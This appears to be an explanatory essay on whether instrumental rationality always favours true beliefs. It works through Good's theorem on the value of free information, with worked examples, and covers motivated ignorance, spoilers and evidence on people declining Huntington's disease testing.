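# Does instrumental rationality always favour true beliefs? When ignorance serves an agent's goals

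## What the question asks

People usually get more of what they want when they know more. A cook who knows what is in the cupboard, for example, buys the right groceries. According to Good's theorem, a result in decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty), free information never lowers an agent's expected success if certain assumptions hold. But everyday life has exceptions. *The true, the good and the justified* (Gélineau, 2025) describes a viewer who loves a new crime series but hasn't finished it. A friend, thinking she has, asks whether she was surprised that Colonel Mustard was the murderer. The viewer gains a true belief for free and on good evidence, but she would have had a better evening without it.

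The question takes an agent's aim as given, whether that is pleasure, money or the good of somebody else, and asks whether knowing more always helps the agent achieve it. Many people also value knowledge for its own sake, and they may be right to. But a viewer who cared more about knowing the truth than about suspense would have a different aim, and the friend would have helped her achieve it.

### Two kinds of rationality

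The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines an agent as instrumentally rational insofar as she takes suitable means to her ends, whatever those ends are. For example, someone who wants a gin and tonic reaches for the gin. An agent is epistemically rational insofar as she believes what her evidence supports, to the degree that it supports it. Someone who sees wet streets in the morning, for instance, thinks that it probably rained. An example in the encyclopedia shows why an agent usually needs both kinds of rationality. A woman who wants a gin and tonic picks up a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin. Her choice fits her aim and her beliefs, but it will lead her to drink petrol.

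Decision theory makes these ideas exact. A credence is a degree of belief on the scale of probability. A traveller who has no idea whether her train leaves at eight or at nine has a credence of 0.5 in each. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, gives the example of a bet that pays $1,000 if a card drawn at random is anything but an ace and costs $1,000 if it is an ace. If dollars measure utility, the bet is worth 12/13 × 1,000 − 1/13 × 1,000, or about $846. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent who learns E sets her new credence in H to her old credence in H given E. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 13 chance that the card is a king, and then learns that it is a jack, queen or king, should move to 1 in 3. Nobody meets these standards all the time, and Loewer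 treats them as an ideal, like logical consistency. A person who notices that she falls short needs some excuse, such as lack of time, for not correcting it.

Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that epistemic rationality is not simply instrumental rationality with truth as the aim. The philosopher W. V. Quine had taken roughly the opposite view when he called the theory of how we ought to reason a branch of engineering. Kelly pointed out that if reasons to believe were instrumental, they should change with a person's goals, and they do not seem to. Knowing the truth about Colonel Mustard serves none of the viewer's goals and defeats one of them. Yet once her friend has spoken, she has excellent evidence, and it would be irrational for her to keep suspecting the butler. Gélineau adds the case of a parent who finds relatives' belongings in a child's coat pockets after several of those relatives have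 complained of thefts. The parent ought, epistemically, to believe that the child steals, however much misery the belief brings.

Adam Leite defended the instrumental view by distinguishing having evidence from having a reason to form a belief, since we have strong evidence for countless propositions that it would be pointless to form any opinion about. Kelly answered that, if so, it should sound ordinary to say "I have overwhelming evidence for this, but no reason to think it true", and it doesn't. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, try to defend the instrumental view by comparing evidence with financial reasons. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket whenever buying it maximizes the buyer's expected gain, even if she has no interest in money, but it is a reason *for her* only if she wants the money. They think evidence likewise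 gives a reason to believe something relative to the goal of believing the truth about it, and that Kelly's sentence sounds odd because we take that goal for granted in conversation.

The rescue may well work, but it concedes most of what Kelly wanted, because what is epistemically rational for the viewer no longer depends on what she actually wants. Both camps can therefore agree on the only point needed to ask about ignorance, that a belief may fit the evidence and still work against the believer's aims.

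Kelly's argument also concerns only how to respond to evidence one already has. It doesn't require the viewer to look up the ending, and if she leaves the room before her friend can speak, she hasn't misjudged any evidence. Williams (2020) allows in a footnote to *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics* that avoiding information may not by itself make someone epistemically irrational.

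### Ways of not knowing

Lacking a belief is different from holding a false one. The viewer who has not heard the ending spreads her credence over the suspects and makes no mistake. A man who believes his journey to work takes forty-five minutes when it takes thirty is mistaken, though Gélineau observes that the belief may serve him well if he tends to run late. He may have formed it innocently, for instance from an old timetable. In self-deception, by contrast, a motive biases how a person handles her evidence, usually without her noticing. A wife in denial about her husband's affair may have all the evidence she needs and keep explaining it away.

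In practice, deliberate ignorance and self-deception overlap. Some philosophers hold that a person can know full well why she is staying ignorant, whereas a self-deceiver cannot know what she is doing. Williams thinks this kind of self-knowledge comes in degrees, and that someone who keeps putting off a medical test may only dimly see why. She may also be putting it off to protect her belief that she is healthy, in which case her ignorance of the result helps sustain that belief. Even so, plain ignorance is the cleaner test of whether true beliefs always serve an agent's goals, because an agent can stay ignorant while treating all its evidence properly, whereas self-deception requires treating some of it badly.

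People also stay ignorant for different reasons. In 1957 Anthony Downs offered an explanation of why voters know so little about politics. One vote has next to no effect on what a government does, so the time a voter would need to inform herself is worth far more to her than anything she could gain from it. Social scientists call this rational ignorance, and it arises because finding out takes time and effort. Williams contrasts it with motivated ignorance, in which people avoid knowledge because having it would itself be bad for them. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, refuse a test that is free, accurate and anonymous. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the information takes no time, effort or money to get. Downs's voter would then have no reason to refuse it, but someone who fears the test result still would.

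Only motivated ignorance threatens the idea that truth always serves one's aims, because it involves avoiding knowledge that would itself hinder those aims. Downs's voter stays uninformed because learning the truth would take more effort than it is worth, and nobody doubted that this can happen.

Which of the two explains real voters is a separate question. Williams points out that if people were only saving effort, their errors should scatter randomly around the truth, but they lean in particular directions. The people who score highest on tests of careful reasoning are also the most divided over climate change. Williams suspects that for many of them an accurate opinion would lower their standing in their own political group. *Political ignorance is both rational and radical* sets out the case of other critics of Downs, who deny that voters weigh whether political information is worth the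 effort and say they simply never concern themselves with it. If so, much political ignorance is neither rational nor motivated in the senses above, because nobody chose it.

An agent can have a motive for staying ignorant and still be unwise to do so. The novelist Douglas Adams imagined sunglasses that turn black at the first hint of danger, so the wearer never sees anything alarming but the danger remains. Williams holds that motivated ignorance is instrumentally rational when the choice to stay ignorant responds properly to the agent's evidence about the drawbacks and benefits of knowing.

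### Bad luck and bad bets

Hindsight makes it easy to find cases in which knowledge did harm. The philosopher Stephen Stich invented one about a man called Harry, who knows that his morning flight leaves at either eight or nine. It leaves at eight, and it will crash. If Harry believes the truth he catches the plane and dies. If he wrongly believes that it leaves at nine, he turns up late and lives. Loewer gives Harry's problem numbers. Harry must decide whether to leave home at seven, in time for an eight o'clock flight, or at eight:

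| | Flight at eight, and the eight o'clock plane crashes | Flight at eight, no crash | Flight at nine, and the eight o'clock plane crashes | Flight at nine, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of leaving home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility of leaving home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Harry's credence | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Leaving at seven has an expected utility of 9.9 and leaving at eight 9.5, so if Harry doesn't check the departure time, he leaves at seven. If he checks and learns that the plane leaves at eight, he still leaves home at seven, with an expected utility of 9.8. If he learns that it leaves at nine, he stays at home for another hour, with an expected utility of 11. The average is 10.4, which is 0.5 more than he gets by not checking. Checking was therefore a good bet, and the crash was bad luck, as turning up an ace would be in the card game. Ignorance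 would not have saved him, because he would also have left at seven and boarded the same plane if he hadn't checked. Only a false belief would have kept him off it, and he had no reason to want one.

The question about ignorance concerns cases in which an agent can see, before looking, that it should expect to do worse by looking. The viewer is in one of them, because she knows beforehand that hearing the ending would spoil her evening. Information can also turn out badly when the agent had no reason to expect it, but that is obvious and does little to answer the question.

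### Whether truth is what makes beliefs useful

In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds work so that we end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He contends that most of us, once we see clearly what truth is, will not find the offer especially tempting. On his account, a belief is a brain state, and it is true if the proposition we match it with is true. But other ways of matching are possible. We match the belief that Thales drank water with the proposition that a certain ancient sage drank H2O. Somebody could instead match it with the proposition that he drank either H2O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that seems just like water. Stich calls beliefs that come out right on this second scheme TRUE*. There are endlessly many such properties, and he thinks we care about truth rather than the others largely through an accident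 of culture. That gives us little reason to expect truth to be the best of them at getting us what we want. Harry, for example, would do better with beliefs that are true on every subject except his departure time, where eight and nine are swapped.

*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) gives one quick answer by analogy, that a moped may be a pretty good way of getting to work without being the best. Loewer goes further by considering what Harry could actually set out to do, which makes his the best reply to Stich. Suppose that, before checking the departure time, Harry chooses between believing what he reads and believing the reverse. (He must then forget having chosen, since nobody can knowingly believe the reverse of what he has just read.) Believing what he reads is worth 10.4, as before. Under the reverse policy, he leaves too late for an eight o'clock flight and needlessly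 early for a nine o'clock one, for an average value of 9 (Loewer prints 8.9, but his own table gives 9). Beliefs that lead to the best result in the actual circumstances, including the crash, would serve Harry better than true ones. But he could aim for such beliefs only by finding out about the crash, which means getting a true belief about something else. If someone had persuaded him that he should follow the reverse policy, he would in effect have learned that the plane was going to crash. Hilary Kornblith made the related point that whatever a person wants, she has an interest in true beliefs about which plans will achieve it.

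Loewer acknowledges that his calculation shows only what is rational for Harry given Harry's own credences. Suppose Harry's flight leaves at eight and, unknown to him, is very likely to crash. Suppose also that his credences, unlike those in the table, favour a nine o'clock departure so strongly that he would leave home at eight unless he checked. He would then miss the flight, so by the real chances he does better not to check. Loewer can answer this possibility only by appealing to experience. People who read timetables catch more trains, doctors who run tests first get better results, and a species whose members were usually in Harry's position would not have survived long. This is good evidence for a general habit of seeking the truth, but it does not guarantee that seeking it will help on a particular occasion.

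*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* uses Stich's idea differently. Suppose that one brand of hammer is sturdy and blue and another is fragile and yellow. Blue hammers drive nails better, but only because they are sturdy. The paper argues that truth is like the colour. A woman who truly believes that aspirin will cure her headache gets no relief if a prankster has filled the bottle with sugar pills, and some false beliefs lead people to what they want by luck. A belief is helpful, in the sense used here, if acting on it would achieve the agent's goal. Once we know that a belief is helpful, we know that acting on it will succeed, so learning that it is also true cannot make success more likely. In technical terms, helpfulness screens truth off from success, so truth is at most a sign of whatever causes success.

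This argument looks too strong. Helpfulness is defined partly by success, and a property defined that way would screen off anything else. For example, a hammer's sturdiness adds nothing once we know that the hammer would drive the nail. The paper answers the complaint that helpfulness is an artificial property by arguing that our usual way of matching beliefs with propositions is just as jumbled, but that doesn't address this worry. Even if the argument succeeds, it changes little in practice. As the paper grants, a shopper who can see a hammer's colour but cannot judge its sturdiness should still buy the blue one.

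The advice can change when believing something itself brings a reward or a loss. Loewer mentions such rewards and losses but sets them aside. In one of his examples, finding out the truth is worth 3.2 units to the agent, and a policy of believing the opposite loses her 6. If someone gives her a reward of 10 units for following the second policy, it becomes the better choice. The viewer's ruined suspense is a loss of this kind, because it comes from knowing, whatever she then does.

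## The theorem that free information never hurts

Harry gained half a unit of expected utility by checking when his plane left. Good's theorem implies that checking would not have lowered his expected utility under any other payoffs and credences either. This holds as long as knowing the departure time brings no reward or loss of its own and a few other conditions are met.

### Where the theorem came from

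The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle about evidence. Suppose a playing card lies face down. Three of the thirteen ranks are court cards (jack, queen and king), so the probability that it is a court card is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only one in five marked cards is a court card, so given the mark, the probability is 1/5. Each figure is correct given the evidence behind it, and the puzzle is why anyone should prefer the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds versions of the puzzle in C. D. Broad in 1914 and in John Maynard Keynes, who called it "highly perplexing" in 1921.

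The card example comes from Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published an answer in 1931, soon after spending a year at Cambridge. She compared two ways of facing the same long series of bets, one with a fuller description of each event than the other. Torsell illustrates her argument with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%, and the average over the whole bag is 50%. Suppose two coins in five are red and the rest blue, and a bettor wins £1 for each correct call and loses £1 for each wrong one. She can expect only to break even if she can't see the colours, but if she can, she calls heads on red and tails on blue and makes 48 pence a toss on average. Hosiasson's answer to the puzzle was that we prefer probabilities based on more evidence because we do better by acting on them.

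Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had proved a similar result in two manuscript pages he never published. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found them in 1986, and they appeared in print as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). The statistician L. J. Savage gave an independent proof in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954), the book that set out the standard modern theory of expected utility.

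The theorem is named after I. J. Good because of a three-page note he published in 1967. Good was replying to A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why someone betting on a horse called Eclipse should use everything she knows about the race rather than just the fact that the champion jockey will ride him. Good treated reviewing what one already knows as another free observation, so the theorem applies to it too. He remarked that the link between using all one's evidence and choosing rationally had escaped "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", meaning Ayer and the people who discussed his paper. Hosiasson and Ramsey had seen this link more than thirty years before Good's note.

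Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Hosiasson with the theorem outright. Torsell is a little more cautious, because Hosiasson's argument concerned a special series of bets and included some assumptions about how often each kind of event occurs. He thinks that her main argument didn't need those assumptions and that its core mathematics is the same as Good's. Good's version is more general because it covers any decision.

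### The proof

A farmer has one field to plant. Barley will bring in 40 whatever the soil is like. Saffron will bring in 100 if the soil suits it and nothing if it doesn't, and her credence that the soil suits it is 0.3. If she chooses now, saffron's expected return is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she plants barley.

Now suppose that a neighbour who has surveyed the field offers to tell her, for free, whether the soil suits saffron. He will say yes with probability 0.3, in which case she will plant saffron and make 100. Otherwise she will plant barley and make 40. Asking first is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58, and the information is worth 58 − 40 = 18.

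In both calculations the farmer averages over the possible soil conditions and picks the best crop, but in a different order. If she chooses now, she works out an average for each crop and picks the larger, which gives the maximum of the averages. If she asks first, she picks the best crop for each answer and then averages over the answers, which gives the average of the maxima. The proof shows that the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

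A is any act open to the agent, S is any state the world might be in, and U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. E is any possible answer to her question. Exactly one answer is true, and she will learn which. Cr is her credence, and Σ means "add up over all the possibilities".

1. If the agent chooses now, the expected utility of an act is EU(A) = Σ Cr(S) × U(A, S), adding over the states.
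2. If she has learned E and conditionalized on it, the expected utility of the same act is EU(A | E) = Σ Cr(S | E) × U(A, S).
3. Her present credence in each state is an average of the credences she would have after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks the answer is. The expected utility of an act now is therefore also an average: EU(A) = Σ Cr(E) × EU(A | E), adding over the answers.
4. Choosing now means picking one act for all the answers at once. It is worth the largest value that Σ Cr(E) × EU(A | E) takes for any single act.
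5. Choosing after learning means picking the best act for each answer. It is worth Σ Cr(E) × (the largest EU(A | E) for that E).
6. Call the act she would choose now A*. After any particular answer, the best act is at least as good as A*, because A* is still available and she could choose it again. This holds for every answer, so it holds for the average over them. Choosing after learning is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now.

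The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* mistakenly gives the maximum of the average as the larger quantity in the last comparison. In the farmer's example, the maximum of the average was 40 and the average of the maxima was 58. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the argument to setting taxes. If the American government wants to maximise total income, picking the best tax regime for each state separately can't do worse than picking one regime for the whole country.

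Savage reaches the same conclusion more quickly. A shopper can buy none, one, two or three pounds of grapes, which may be poor, fair or excellent. The grocer offers him a taste, which can turn out in five ways. Before tasting, the shopper can plan how much to buy after each result, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible plans. In four of them he buys the same quantity however the grapes taste. Those are exactly his options if he declines the taste, and they remain open if he accepts because, in Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation". Tasting adds 1,020 plans and takes none away, so the best plan can't get worse.

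With Savage's figures, the shopper's best choice without tasting is to buy one pound, which is worth 1 unit of utility. Tasting first raises the value of his best plan to about 1.26, and knowing the quality for certain would raise it to 2. If he knew the quality, he would buy no poor grapes, one pound of fair ones or three pounds of excellent ones, but never two pounds. Yet two pounds is the right amount after a promising taste that leaves him unsure whether the grapes are fair or excellent.

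Pettigrew explains the theorem without algebra, using what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republicans would. Since he would buy it either way, he should buy it without waiting to find out. The farmer can reason the same way about asking her neighbour. Whichever answer she gets, she will then consider her choice of crop at least as good as the one she would have made in ignorance, so she should ask.

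### A test that can be wrong

The neighbour was always right. Suppose instead that the farmer has a free soil test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the soil suits saffron. If it comes out positive, her credence that the soil suits saffron rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. Saffron is then worth about 63, so she plants it. If the test comes out negative, her credence falls to about 0.10 and she plants barley. There are four ways this can go:

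| | Chance | What she plants | What she makes | What she would have made without the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil suits saffron, test positive | 0.24 | Saffron | 100 | 40 |
| Soil suits saffron, test negative | 0.06 | Barley | 40 | 40 |
| Soil does not suit saffron, test positive | 0.14 | Saffron | 0 | 40 |
| Soil does not suit saffron, test negative | 0.56 | Barley | 40 | 40 |

The average is 0.24 × 100 + 0.62 × 40 = 48.8, so the test is worth 8.8 to her. But in 14% of cases a false positive leads her to plant saffron in the wrong soil, and she makes nothing instead of 40. She accepts that risk in return for a 24% chance of making an extra 60, for the same net gain of 0.24 × 60 − 0.14 × 40 = 8.8. Even if she gets a false positive, she was right to take the test, just as Harry was right to check his departure time.

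The test is wrong in another 6% of cases, when the soil suits saffron but the result is negative. Those errors leave the farmer no worse off than if she hadn't tested, because she would have planted barley anyway.

An agent can lose in this way even if everything she learns is true. In an example of Pettigrew's, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so she would stay in. If she learns, correctly, that it isn't raining, going out is now worth 10 on average. She goes out, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good bet, because she would go out in sunshine or wind and stay in when it rains, which is worth about 9.3 on average, compared with 8 if she doesn't find out.

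### When information is worth nothing

Information has no value to an agent if the act she would choose now remains at least tied for best after every answer to which she gives some credence. Otherwise its value is positive. Suppose the farmer's soil test is right only 60% of the time. A positive result raises her credence from 0.3 to about 0.39, which makes saffron worth about 39. That is still less than barley, so she plants barley whatever the result. The test has to be right more than about 61% of the time to be worth anything to her.

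A test can be useful without being accurate, though. One that was right only 20% of the time would be just as useful as one that was right 80% of the time, provided she knew how often it was wrong, because she could do the opposite of what the result suggested.

Savage distinguishes information that is irrelevant to one decision from information that is "utterly irrelevant", which would not change the agent's credences and so would be worthless for any decision about the same question. The 60% test is irrelevant only in the first sense. If barley brought in 35 instead of 40, a positive result would make the farmer switch to saffron, and the test would be worth 1.9.

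Ramsey drew a graph that shows why the value of free information can be zero but never negative. In the farmer's case, the horizontal axis is her credence that the soil suits saffron, and the vertical axis is the expected utility of her best choice. The graph is flat at 40 until her credence reaches 0.4, since up to that point she plants barley. After that it climbs steadily to 100. The 80% test moves her credence from 0.3 to either 0.10 or 0.63. A straight line joining the points on the graph at those two credences has a height of 48.8 at 0.3, which is the expected utility of testing first. The graph itself is at 40 there. Because the graph only bends upwards, a line joining two of its points never passes below it. The 60% test moves her credence only to 0.22 or 0.39, where the graph is flat, so the line and the graph coincide and she gains nothing.

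Ramsey's own graph was a smooth curve with no straight stretches. He had in mind someone who can adjust her actions by tiny amounts, like a farmer who can divide a field between two crops in any proportion. The best division shifts with every change in her credence, so any evidence that bears on the question is worth something to her.

All this depends on the agent being free to ignore a result. If the farmer had to plant whatever the 60% test favoured, her expected utility would be 0.18 × 100 + 0.54 × 40 = 39.6, slightly less than the 40 she gets from planting barley without a test. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that free information can harm agents with vague probabilities if they must act on it.

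Most information isn't free, but the same calculation gives the most utility an agent should give up for it. For the farmer, that is 8.8 units for the 80% test and 18 for the survey. Pettigrew points out that Hosiasson's approach also lets us compare sources. If an agent would have to give up the same amount for either of two sources, and one reveals everything the other does and more, the fuller one is never the worse choice.

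### Evidence one is not sure of

So far the farmer has always learned something for certain, if only that a test came out positive. Much of what people learn is less certain. Suppose she passes the field at dusk and tries to see whether the soil is dark, which would be a good sign for saffron. She comes away fairly confident that it is dark, but she can't describe what she saw in a sentence she is certain of, so she has nothing to conditionalize on.

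Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. The farmer keeps unchanged her credence that the soil suits saffron *if it is dark*, say 0.6, and her credence that it suits saffron *if it is pale*, say 0.1. She then averages the two, weighting each by her new credence that the soil is that colour. If she is now 0.8 confident that the soil is dark, her credence that it suits saffron becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

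In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), Graves proved that free information still never has negative expected value for an agent who learns by Jeffrey's rule. Good's case is the special case in which the agent learns something for certain. Suppose the farmer can glance at the soil in bad light. She thinks there is a one in three chance that the glance will leave her 0.8 confident that the soil is dark, and a two in three chance that it will leave her 0.2 confident. In the first case she will plant saffron, with an expected utility of 50. In the second her credence that the soil suits saffron will be 0.2, and she will plant barley for 40. The average is about 43.3, so the glance is worth about 3.3 to her.

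Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* why the proof still works when the farmer can't describe beforehand what she will see. She can describe the credences she might end up with, so she can treat "I end up 0.8 confident that the soil is dark" as though it were an answer to a question, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

This works only if she trusts the glance. Supposing that she will end up 0.8 confident of something, she must already be 0.8 confident of it. The credences she might end up with then average out to her current one, as they do here: 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.3. Ramsey's picture requires nothing more. Skyrms shows that, given this trust, the theorem holds however the agent comes to change her mind, even if she observes nothing new and only thinks. An agent who knows she will conditionalize on the true answer to a question automatically meets the condition.

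### What the proof assumes

The algebra is sound, and Ahmed and Salow accept that the proof is valid. They argue that the theorem may be false all the same, because some of its premises may be false. One premise matters only to mathematicians. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which calls the theorem a cornerstone of decision theory, notes that the agent's credences must add up to one in the ordinary way even when there are infinitely many possibilities. Five other assumptions matter more in practice. Each of them has exceptions, which are the subject of what follows:

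- Knowing does not alter the payoffs. The farmer's saffron sells for the same price whether or not she knew that the soil suited it, and the proof uses the same utilities before and after she learns. Ahmed and Salow count anything the agent minds about knowing as a cost, so that such information isn't free in the first place. If "free" means only that it takes no money, time or effort to obtain, as it does here, then free information can break this assumption.
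- Nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. The merchant who sells saffron bulbs, for example, does not put up his prices on hearing that the farmer has tested her soil.
- The states do not depend on whether the agent looks. Testing the soil doesn't change it, whereas someone who makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it, as in a film scene that Skyrms recalls, no longer has a usable match. Nor is the farmer's decision to test a sign of what the soil is like.
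- The agent maximizes expected utility and expects to conditionalize on what she learns. Skyrms points out that it isn't enough for her to do these things when the time comes. She must also be certain beforehand that she will, or she has no reason to value the test at 8.8. She must be able to tell which answer she has received, too.
- The agent's aim stays the same after she learns. The farmer judges the test by how much she expects to make from the field, and once she has the result, that is still what she wants.

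## When knowing spoils the outcome

A crime novel, unlike the farmer's saffron, can lose its value to someone who learns how it ends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense. Before choosing, she could look at a plot summary that names the villain. She does better not to look, because once she knew the ending she would rather read the biography.

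### The step that fails

Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the ending and 3 if she does, while the biography is worth 6. If she doesn't look at the summary, she reads the novel and gets 10, but if she does, she reads the biography and gets 6. The summary is true and free to read, yet looking at it leaves her 4 units worse off, whoever the villain is.

The proof gives a different answer because it uses a single value for each act in each state of the world. Reading the novel is worth 10 whether the butler or the doctor did it. She would read it after either answer, so the summary comes out as worth nothing. But once she has looked at the summary, the novel's value should drop to 3. The last step of the proof then fails, because it relies on the agent being able to repeat the choice she would have made in ignorance. She can still read the novel, but it won't give her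 the same evening. Unlike Savage's shopper, who was free to ignore how the grapes tasted, she can't ignore the murderer's name just by deciding to.

The blog post traces the trouble to what she learns. Her enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is, so if she conditionalizes only on "the butler did it", she should still expect to enjoy the novel. A second fact, that she now *knows* the butler did it, spoils the novel. We could write this fact into each possible answer, but then the answers would leave out every case in which she doesn't know the ending, and the proof needs a list of answers of which exactly one is bound to be true. Strictly speaking, this problem comes up whenever anyone learns anything, though it is usually harmless.

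### Who would rather not know

Suspense is a small matter, but people also turn down knowledge about the most serious things in their lives. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret*, had interviewers visit 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population by age, sex, region and size of town. The interviewers asked ten questions about what people would want to know. These are the German figures:

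| Question | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| What your partner will die of | 90.4% |
| When you will die | 87.7% |
| What you will die of | 87.3% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |
| How a football match ended, while you are watching a recording | 76.9% |
| What you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% |
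| Whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine | 48.6% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% |

The Spanish answers were similar overall, though more Spaniards wanted their Christmas presents to be a surprise (69.2%) and fewer wanted to wait to learn the sex of a child (34.7%). Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything.

These numbers don't show how often people avoid information in general, because the researchers chose questions whose answers people seemed likely to avoid. They left out questions such as next week's winning lottery numbers. In the sapphire question, people may also have declined the test because it cost 50 euros and they couldn't return the stone anyway. All the choices were hypothetical. Still, nearly nine in ten people declined to learn a date of death, even though it would be very useful to anyone deciding how much to save or when to retire.

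Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the answers by regret. In their theory, a person considers the possible news that would affect her most, good or bad, and refuses to know if it is bad, however unlikely it is. Someone who follows this rule isn't maximizing expected utility, so Good's theorem doesn't cover her. The evidence for the rule is indirect. The theory predicts that people who prefer a sure sum to a gamble will also be more likely to choose ignorance, and they were, but only by about 4 percentage points for gambles over gains and 3 for gambles over losses. A person could also refuse for the much simpler reason that she expects bad news to make her miserable.

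### The Huntington's test

Huntington's disease better shows what people do when the choice is real. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, death follows about twenty years later, and there is no cure. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of carrying the gene variant that causes it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether they do.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, followed 1,001 untested people at risk in the United States and Canada. Over ten years about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before they showed any signs of the disease. The test was cheap. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the consultations that most clinics require might double the bill. Insurance would have covered it, but many people paid for themselves, probably to keep the result private.

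Other figures vary. *Huntington's disease*, a clinical primer for hospital doctors, reports that under 20% of at-risk people ask for the test. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a much earlier Canadian study in which only about 10% of adults with a family history *declined* a test. That result is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, unless the study mostly reached people already interested in testing.

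The primer attributes the low demand mainly to the lack of any treatment that slows the disease. If so, dread may have little to do with it. A result that changed no decisions would have no practical value, so even a small bill would be reason enough to decline the test. But people do act on what they know about their status. In the study by Oster and colleagues, those who were sure they carried the variant were more than twice as likely to retire as those who were sure they didn't, after adjusting for age, sex and education. They were also more likely to make major changes to their finances. The test therefore has practical value for at least some people who refuse it. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists fear of a bad result among the common reasons for declining, along with worry about what it would mean for one's children.

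An experiment on herpes distinguishes more clearly between dread of a result and the cost of getting it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) report in *Information Avoidance* that 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of the virus, and 16% did so for the type that most participants considered more serious. Nobody would pay to avoid information that was merely useless. Even so, the large majority didn't pay, and it is easy to overstate fear as an explanation. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result, but fewer than a quarter of these said they had been afraid to hear it.

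### Counting dread and hope

Standard decision theory can easily account for dread by including in the agent's utility how she feels while she waits, as well as what eventually happens to her. Economists call this anticipatory utility. It is less obvious that anticipatory utility gives anyone a reason to stay ignorant, because testing can bring relief as well as bad news.

Suppose a woman has a 50% risk of carrying the gene variant that causes Huntington's disease. Over the coming years, she would suffer 60 units of dread if she knew she had the variant and none if she knew she didn't. If her dread is proportional to her credence that she has it, she will suffer 30 units without the test. Testing gives her an even chance of 60 or 0, which also averages 30. Since testing doesn't change her expected dread, she should take the test if it would help her plan.

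But many people at even odds manage not to think about it. Suppose she does too, and suffers only 10 units of dread without the test. Testing would raise her expected dread to 30, so if better planning is worth 15 units to her, she is 5 units better off not taking the test. Information couldn't hurt the farmer because Ramsey's graph only bent upwards, but dread that stays low until the bad news is nearly certain bends the graph downwards.

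Knowing the outcome can also spoil the enjoyment of hoping for it. An applicant with a one in ten chance of getting a job she longs for may get far more than a tenth as much enjoyment from a week of waiting for the letter as she would from a week of knowing she had got the job. Learning the result early would then lower the enjoyment she can expect.

The woman in this example has made no epistemic error. Her credence is 50%, as it should be, and she has chosen not to find out more. Oster and colleagues offer a different model because the people they studied were not like her. Untested people in whom examiners saw unmistakable signs of the disease put their own chance of carrying the variant at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying it. The examiners had not told them about the signs. Most untested people also went on making decisions about retirement and money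 as if they were sure they didn't carry the variant.

In this model, which builds on work by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, someone who hasn't taken the test can choose whatever belief suits her, but must then act on it. Being healthy is worth 1 and being sick is worth 0, provided she has planned for the outcome that occurs. If she plans for health and turns out to be sick, she loses a further amount, Ω. Looking forward to an outcome is worth a fraction δ of the outcome's value, and p is her actual chance of being sick.

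1. If she takes the test, she plans correctly and looks forward to whatever is coming. On average this is worth (1 + δ) × (1 − p).
2. If she doesn't, and persuades herself that she is healthy, she enjoys the full δ while she waits. What then happens to her is worth (1 − p) − p × Ω on average.
3. Subtracting the second from the first, the test is worth p × (Ω − δ), less whatever she pays for it.

The test benefits her only if planning for the wrong future harms her more (Ω) than hopeful anticipation is worth to her (δ). With p = 0.5, Ω = 0.4 and δ = 0.6, the test lowers her expected utility by 0.1, even if it is free. With δ = 0.2, it raises her expected utility by 0.1. In the second case, the test also becomes more valuable as her risk grows, until the risk is so high that she would start planning for illness without it. This fits the data, in which people were most likely to get tested after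 their symptoms had worsened. A model without anticipation cannot explain the overly optimistic beliefs.

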